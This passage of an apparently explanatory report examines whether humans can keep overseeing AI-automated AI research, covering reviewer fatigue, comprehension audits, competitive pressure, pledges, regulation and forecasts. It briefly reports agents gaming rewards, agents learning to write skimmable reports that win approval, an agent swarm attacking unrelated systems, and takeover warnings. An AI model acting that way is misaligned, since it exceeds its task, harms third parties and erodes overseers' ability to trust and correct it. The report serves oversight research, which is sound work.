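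Chan and colleagues include this loss of hands-on knowledge among the ways automation could affect the oversight gap.

| | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People's ability to oversee, and the oversight they carry out | Researchers have more time to check work. Agents leave detailed records. AI speeds up the development of oversight tools. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which people wouldn't accept for themselves. | Results are harder to follow and errors harder to notice. Companies employ fewer researchers, and those who remain know the systems less well. Time pressure makes people careless. A handful of people may end up deciding whether to build dangerous capabilities. |
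| The amount of oversight the work needs | More capable agents may make fewer errors than people. | Agents may make more errors than people, for example because they game their rewards or somebody has tampered with their training data. They produce more work to check, and each decision may have larger consequences. |

Chan and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these effects are, but several of the helpful ones depend on people still understanding the work. Detailed records are useful to somebody who knows what to look for, and an extra hour of checking achieves little if the reviewer can't recognise a bad experiment.

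Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people were checking code less thoroughly in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, or by 202% among those who showed signs of using AI. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

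With three times as much code and 36% of the previous comment rate, the total number of comments is about the same as before. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but spreading their attention over much more code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, though, and cleaner code would receive fewer of them.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to plan for these weaknesses. Reviewers could write down what they expect before seeing an agent's result. Someone who expected the stricter filter to gain half a point would be more likely to check the training data if it gained two. Companies could also rotate reviewers between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and not let anyone approve work if they benefit from its approval. They could give reviewers who miss a planted error a break or retraining.

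Some of these measures have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Timing reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a report open without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. This second argument seems stronger, since a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but only if people still have the ability and patience to question them.

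Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training agents on human approval. If tired reviewers approve confident reports that are easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals will learn to write such reports. Reviewers would then have even less reason to read closely. Mitchell and colleagues predict this loop but don't document a case of it.

### An oral exam for research teams

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly with *comprehension audits*. An auditor, ideally from outside the company, selects a piece of work, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The people who directed the work and accepted its results then explain it in a meeting of about 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They get short notice so that they can't study the work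 just for the meeting.

The team has to show that it thoroughly understands the design, software and process behind the work, and that it knows the findings and analysis well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer each important question. If an auditor asked how the team on the filter project knew that the benchmark's questions weren't in the training data, "the agent's report said so" would be a bad answer.

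The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the team pauses development and the company holds back any dependent system until the team can show that it understands the work. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The rules forbid punishing individuals, which gives people less reason to bluff.

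Auditors would choose some work at random, and some because it is important or shows signs of little human attention. If a team would fail an audit on a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 random audits.

As with sampled reports, random audits are better at revealing a widespread problem than a single dangerous misunderstanding. If a company produces 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and audits 17 at random, each piece has a 1.7% chance of being audited. Even if all 17 pass, that is consistent with about 16% of the work deserving to fail. Every change to the recipe for the company's largest model would therefore merit an audit. Work that passes can still be wrong, because the grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding.

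The meetings themselves would take little of a company's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to set up access and introduce the auditors to the company. Those 150 hours are less than a third of one person's working time over the three months.

Being ready for an audit would take far more time. If 500 researchers each spent two extra hours a week keeping up with their agents' work, that would take 13,000 hours over the same three months. But much of the purpose of an audit is to get people to spend that time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

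The standard could be hard to meet. It requires a thorough understanding of how the software behaves, but the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Nobody has yet piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passed a pilot, that could mean either that researchers understand their work well or that the audits miss gaps in their understanding.

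### Managers who couldn't do the work either

Perhaps research directors can supervise agents whose work they couldn't reproduce, as managers have always done with human experts. A hospital director, for example, can't perform heart surgery, but directs surgeons by looking at their qualifications, their results and what other surgeons think of them.

This is a good defence of directors who don't understand the details. Comprehension audits allow for it, because they only require that somebody responsible for the work understands each part. But in the hospital, several people understand the operation, and they can say so if a colleague does it badly. If agents do the research and their supervisors only read summaries, there may be nobody who understands the work well enough to do that.

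Track records are also less useful for judging agents than for judging people. A surgeon who has done 2,000 operations will have much the same skill next week, but a company may replace the model behind its agents within months, and the new model starts with hardly any record.

Governments license people to run dangerous systems, and Bodkin and colleagues compare their audits with the exams nuclear reactor operators take. However, they note that such exams test knowledge of systems built on well-understood principles. Developers can't yet predict an AI model's behavior by reading its code, so passing an exam would be weaker evidence that somebody could control the model.

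Surgeons are also answerable for their mistakes and can lose their licences. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the blame may fall on a person who approved its work but had little real control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

The comparison also leaves out how delegation affects expertise. When a hospital director leaves surgery to surgeons, they stay in practice and some of them train the next generation, but leaving research to agents keeps no people in practice.

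### Where the next overseers will come from

Anthropic already hires a smaller share of junior technical staff than it used to. Mathematics offers some early evidence on whether young people still want to become experts. In October 2026, three doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from about 60 institutions. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 69.9% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a few months earlier. 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. Romero (2026) adds in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% more.

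People chose whether to take part, so worried mathematicians may be overrepresented. A fall from 90% to 85% also counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%, so we can't infer much about what somebody will do from a change in their chances. The mood was brighter in the summer, when Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported that many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed were optimistic. By October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quoted a prediction that, without adaptation, there would be no more mathematics in 50 years.

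Some senior mathematicians expect people to move from finding proofs to explaining the ones that AI finds and drawing out the new ideas. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only that. If researchers in other fields feel the same, a job that consists only of supervising agents may put off the people best able to do it.

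Students may also be getting less of the training that would prepare them for it. Some respondents said their supervisors often answered questions by telling them to ask the AI. Others said professors had given them AI-generated proofs to check. These students are learning to check proofs before they have had much practice finding them. If it takes eight years to become an independent expert, a fall in the number of students starting in 2026 wouldn't reduce the supply of new experts until 2034, and restoring that supply would take just as long.

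Universities could respond by changing what they teach and reward. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that universities rely more on talks, oral exams, mentoring and joint work, and less on papers alone, when they train and hire mathematicians. Like comprehension audits, these methods check a person's understanding directly instead of inferring it from the output. They also take time from people who already understand the subject.

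Somebody would have to pay for that time. One respondent compared a postdoc's salary of $40,000 a year with $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor, and expected universities to choose the AI. In October, the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. The programme will pay for workshops and for checking AI-assisted results, among other things. An academic cited by DeepTech said the whole sum would support only a few dozen postdocs for two years.

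## Will developers and governments accept the delay that oversight costs?

An AI company that keeps people in charge of its research has to pay their salaries and also works more slowly, which gives its rivals time to catch up. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and only one makes its agents wait for human review. The other will probably release better models sooner, earn more from them and buy more chips. The careful company must then review less or fall behind, and if it falls behind, its reviews no longer cover the most capable models. If this argument is right, human oversight lasts only if it causes little delay, if the careful company is far enough ahead to absorb the delay, or if some rule makes its rivals wait too.

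### What a three-month lead can pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

A three-month lead is about 2,160 hours. If a line of research had to stop for each review, and each review took 4 hours after an average 15-hour wait for a reviewer to come in, the lead would allow about 114 reviews before a rival that never waits caught up. With reviewers working in shifts around the clock, it would allow 540. Reviews that don't hold up the main line of research don't reduce the lead.

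The same lead in capability leaves a developer less time for reviews as research speeds up. If the developer and its rival both start improving their models twice as fast, as Anthropic seems to have done already, the rival reaches the developer's current level in six weeks instead of twelve, which leaves time for half as many reviews.

A company can also wait once per model instead of once per experiment. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security staff could use it immediately. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the shorter 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure.

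This kind of wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, then during a 14-day wait researchers do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so the company loses 2.3 days.

| Wait after each new model | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast |
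|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every six months, and each one doubles the speed of research. A 14-day wait would take more than six years to use up a three-month lead, while a 90-day wait would use it up in one year. The company could therefore sensibly adopt a 14-day wait on its own, but accept a 90-day wait only under a law that also binds its rivals.

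The table also shows that developers who wait voluntarily lose little progress while models contribute little to research, but much more once models contribute a lot, which is when the feedback most needs slowing.

### What a delay can earn

Delay sometimes benefits a careful company, contrary to what the competitive argument assumes. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If one of them had let a rival steal a model, Anthropic could have lost its whole lead.

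Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the pause, having dipped below their IPO price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that any delay frightens shareholders.

Caution can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that having such a lead also speeds up the field.

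Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the rush towards more capable AI. He believes the practices are still inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. The recruiting story also concerns practices that are easy to copy, so it doesn't show that a rival would copy a 90-day wait.

### What developers have said they will do

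In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it can't safeguard well enough. It also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable models.

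The word "fully" could allow for very little supervision. OpenAI is still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. If one person approves each new generation of models, the company could say the process isn't fully autonomous, even if that person understands very little.

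OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more open about the competition. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that the company steers its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he doesn't say that greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants people to stay in the loop and companies to coordinate a slowdown where they need more time. He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against the dangers of other AI.

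In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which one leads. A credible pause would also need agreed terms for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. In January 2026, Amodei had dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI as untenable. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He also thinks a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and that even an extra year or two could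 greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a halt, and says Anthropic would stop only if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

Many of the people who would have to slow down agree with the general aim. "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed. Since heads of research at rival companies backed the same statement, the main obstacle may be that none of them can trust the others to slow down.

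In daily practice, though, their companies are moving the other way. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and also signed, describes a final stage of AI adoption in which people "monitor by exception" while agents start most of the other agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying Anthropic is one stage short of this and "pushing toward" it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position can benefit the leader, so rivals and the public have reason to want someone else to set its terms.

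### What would break each rule

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and help. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless without understanding. Taken literally, the 2024 agreement would let a manager give a single approval in January for everything that agents do to their successor that year.

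The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough. The Act also exempts systems that companies develop solely for scientific research, so it may never apply to the agents that matter most here.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would regulate closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, rather than computing power. Computing power is easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But a cap on computing power also blocks large training runs that are harmless, and it weakens with time. If the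 computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls sixfold each year, a model that needs six times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap in a year.

A rule about the loop covers the dangerous activity more directly, but companies and regulators could argue for years about whether one approval a month keeps the loop open. A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite doubted that any precise rule would work, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

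Amodei's November essay proposes a law that, as Parekh describes it, would require companies to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and would hold back more capable models that lacked matching gains in safety. States could add stricter rules, and a company that followed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

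The waiting period has the clearest test of compliance, since a company can log who uses a model and when. Its weak point is the exemption for safety research. Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress, and gives training on human feedback as an example. A team could spend the waiting period on safety research in good faith and still end up with a more capable model.

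In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

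In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a November statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Rule | What would count as a breach | Who could detect it |
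|---|---|---|
| Human approval for self-improvement (International Dialogues) | Agents change their own successor and nobody has approved it | Staff, or outsiders who can read the company's logs |
| No closed loop (Narayanan) | A new model goes from design to use without a person making any real decision | Someone who can question staff as well as read logs |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Staff use the new model for capability research too early | Embedded assessors with access records |
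| Human control (Burnham) | Unclear until countries agree a text; hiding a serious incident would probably count | Victims, whistleblowers, or inspectors if the Compact provides any |
| Embedded assessors | The company withholds records or censors more than it agreed to | The assessors, if they know what is missing |

Nearly all of these depend on someone having inside access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

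Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. With about 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's busiest platform, each of the six evaluators would also have about 5,000 to watch. They can realistically check whether Anthropic's own monitoring works and whether the company keeps its promises, but not much of the research itself.

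Assessors in California also can't tell what a laboratory in Beijing is doing. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever quietly continues stands to gain a lot. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the methods and the trust. Amodei warns that even among American companies, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

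### Where the law already makes research wait

Medical researchers have accepted mandatory delays for decades. Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it normally has to send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and participants must consent. Later, the company needs the agency's approval to sell the drug.

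These rules have lasted partly because they bind every competitor. A foreign company that wants to sell in America gains little by skipping a trial, because it will need the data. Breaches are also fairly easy to notice, since a company can't openly sell an unapproved drug. Public memory of past harm helped too. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

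The limits also survived partly because lawmakers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adjusted them to reduce the harm from delay. Since 1984, American drug companies have been able to recover part of the patent time they lose to trials and official review. Since 1992, they have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA has committed to deadlines. The FDA also created faster routes to approval after AIDS patients protested that they would die before the trials ended.

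Some of this would carry over to AI. A government could promise to finish its tests within a fixed number of days, and companies could pay for the testers. Amodei has compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and his June proposals modeled regulation on the agency that oversees American aviation. But a drug company earns nothing from a drug until it can sell it, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. A government that controls only sales cannot restrict that use. This is why the power to block internal training and the wait before a model can be used in internal research matter so much in Amodei's proposal.

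Research on human embryos is a less comforting comparison. Since 1990, British law has banned growing them in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries adopted the same limit. For over 20 years the limit hardly constrained scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of it, and five years later the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on going further. The British law still stands, but a limit can look durable for decades just because it hasn't yet stopped anyone from doing what they want.

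### Cures, knowledge and people who want to do science

Delay also harms people outside the industry. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a treatment will save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by one day means about 274 more deaths, and delaying it by 14 days means about 3,800. A 14-day wait for a new model would lead to fewer deaths than that, since researchers would keep working with the older model, but it would still lead to some.

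The deaths caused by delay must be weighed against the risk of a disaster. If a disaster would kill a billion people, a delay that led to 3,800 deaths would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about one in 260,000. Nobody can measure a change that small. People who think disaster is a serious possibility will find the delay obviously worthwhile, while those who consider it science fiction will think only of the patients who die because of it.

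Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, objects to fully automating science even if it is safe. In the essay "Please, don't automate science!", Togelius argues that adding to human knowledge is among the most meaningful things people can do, and that a faster cure for cancer wouldn't be worth it if people could never do science again. Togelius thinks human-led science is already making progress and will probably find such cures eventually.

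Someone who is ill now may find "eventually" hard to accept. Most people are not scientists, and patients could fairly ask why they should wait longer so that researchers can keep work they love. Togelius has a better reply, which is that everyone, including patients, has an interest in people directing their own progress. But that interest doesn't require people to run most experiments themselves.

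Togelius's objection also differs from one based on safety because it would remain even if somebody showed that the systems were safe. A government that slowed AI research for safety would therefore have to decide separately whether to keep places for people in science afterwards, perhaps by paying for them as it pays for orchestras.

Letting people choose the questions and study the results adds little to the wait for a cure, because trials in patients take years whoever designs the drug. Human oversight slows research on AI itself much more, since an experiment there may take five minutes, and that research benefits patients less directly.

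## Why do forecasters disagree about whether people will stay in the loop?

How much a delay matters depends partly on how soon AI could run research without people. Some forecasters expect that ability in 2027, others decades later. Still others think companies will need people even after automating every task they can describe. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because the forecasts describe different events.

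### Earlier pictures

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler pictured automated AI research as a set of specialised services. One might propose a training method, for example, and another might test it. The services could improve each other quickly while people kept choosing what to build. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the funder Open Philanthropy, described a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement" that would do all the work humans do to advance science. He thought there was a roughly even chance of AI that transformative by 2060.

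*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, describes researchers at a fictional company who, by the middle of 2027, wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress by their AI systems. Most of them can no longer contribute anything useful. They still have their jobs and their authority, but they can't follow the work.

### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

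METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to change these forecasters' minds. They take it to mean that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending the rise in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026.

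These methods are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is especially fragile. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, so keeping only the runs that show it means discarding more than 96 in every 100. If AI has contributed less than METR guessed, the February date is based on the wrong runs.

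Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to change the world as much as industrialisation did, but over decades. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that AI could take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In the filter project, that might include noticing that two teams mean different things by "low-quality".

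Narayanan concludes that AI research will still have a human bottleneck, and welcomes it as essential for staying in control. People wouldn't have to approve every task, as long as they could check the whole process at enough points. Narayanan thinks full recursive self-improvement could break this arrangement. The main evidence is from software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. Narayanan expects the same in AI research by default, but doesn't consider it guaranteed.

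In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data stop producing better judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does much of the development but people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress depends on computing power, and people spend most of their effort checking an expanding "virtual lab".

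Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is probably heading into the future where people still direct the work, but it gave no dates. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder who helped write the scenarios, had given a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The two statements are consistent only if the period of human direction is short.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, mostly asks what would happen to oversight rather than predicting dates. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 100 million words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing power, the ratio would reach a million to one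 after four years.

Lermen concludes that people would have to rely on AI summaries that leave out almost everything. Safety research would also fall behind, because an agent can measure a model's coding ability much more easily than its honesty. That would make relying on AI summaries riskier, since safety research is partly meant to produce AI overseers that people can trust.

The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human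 labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. An expert who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 40%.

### Dates that have already moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. One reason for the earlier date was that METR's time horizon had been doubling faster than they had thought.

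By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had moved their dates only slightly earlier and were looking for better methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo still gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The move to 2027 came less than three months later.

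Other people also changed their views in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030, having previously expected it to take at least "the better part of a decade". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

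*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Benjamin Todd was the only person in its data to move a forecast date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who change their minds together are probably reacting to the latest models more than applying a settled theory of how research works.

Recent results still favour the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18.

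The Forecasting Research Institute's panels show the same pattern. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight would take fewer than one and a half doublings, or about five months at METR's latest estimate of the trend.

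The panels have raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since 2025, but they gave these dates before METR's report on Anthropic. Narayanan and Lermen give no dates, and neither do Anthropic's scenarios. That is reasonable when nobody knows the date, but it makes their views harder to test.

### Different events

A "Superhuman AI Researcher" could exist while people still directed all research. The definition compares AI researchers alone with human researchers alone, and leaves out people and AI working together, which most companies would prefer. Suppose a company's AI alone produces 100 units of progress a month, its best people without AI produce 60, and the two together produce 110. The company has passed the milestone but still has a good commercial reason to keep its people.

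People could also leave the loop before AI outperforms them. If AI alone produces 50 units a month and a team of people and AI produces 55, a company might accept the slightly lower output to save on salaries, including those of reviewers.

| Event | Forecast | Could people still direct research? |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers alone beat the best people working without AI | 2027 (AI Futures Project) | Yes, if the company keeps them in charge |
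| AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project) | Formally, but they would struggle to check the work |
| AI research goes on with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | No |
| AI outperforms most professionals in every non-physical job | 2050, if this century (median expert) | Yes |

Only Clark's forecast is directly about people leaving the loop. The AI Futures Project predicts what AI will be able to do if nobody intervenes, and urges companies and governments to intervene. Its members and Narayanan disagree about how close full self-improvement is, but they all consider it dangerous and want people to prevent or delay it.

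"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk by Narayanan, points out that an AI system might "build its successor" by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that work, or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan thinks companies can achieve self-improvement in the lab, but that this wouldn't automatically lead to humanlike AI or economic transformation.

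The dates for AI research and for all occupations can therefore both be right. A model could take over AI research in 2027 and still fail the panel's test in 2049 because it was worse at probate law than a good probate lawyer. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research is automated, for example while companies collect data in other fields.

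But some of the disagreement would remain even with better definitions. The experts' median answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will outperform most professionals in every non-physical job by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of a harder milestone being reached before 2028.

### The disputes that remain

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle these arguments, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could see a limit on the models' intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around them. One person may see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an acceleration, and another may think AI is only finishing the easy ones.

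It helps if forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for predictions under several hypothetical conditions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a clearer example in April 2026. If AI really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, Greenblatt's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years.

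The table gives each position's answer to the main disputes. Some answers are only implied, and the Institute's summary covers few of these questions.

| Dispute | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor | Anthropic | Lermen | Institute's panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chips or people limit research first? | Neither prevents automation in 2027 | People | People now; chips if AI builds its successors | Assumes research overcomes both limits | Not reported |
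| Can models learn research judgement? | Yes, probably by 2027 | Not soon | Unclear, but improving | More easily where results have a score | Probably this century |
| Do unspecified tasks run out? | Yes | No, they may grow | They are shrinking; direction-setting remains | More slowly in safety research | Slowly |
| Can checking keep up? | Not on current plans | Yes, with enough investment | Uncertain | Probably not | Not reported |
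| Will competition push people out? | Probably, without a coordinated pause | Not if policy prevents it | It could, unless rivals also slow down | Not discussed | Not reported |

### Chips or people

Forecasters disagree about whether chips or people limit the pace of AI research. If chips are the limit, keeping people in the loop adds little delay, but if people are the limit, every approval slows the work. METR's report has intensified this dispute because it is compatible with different explanations of Anthropic's speedup.

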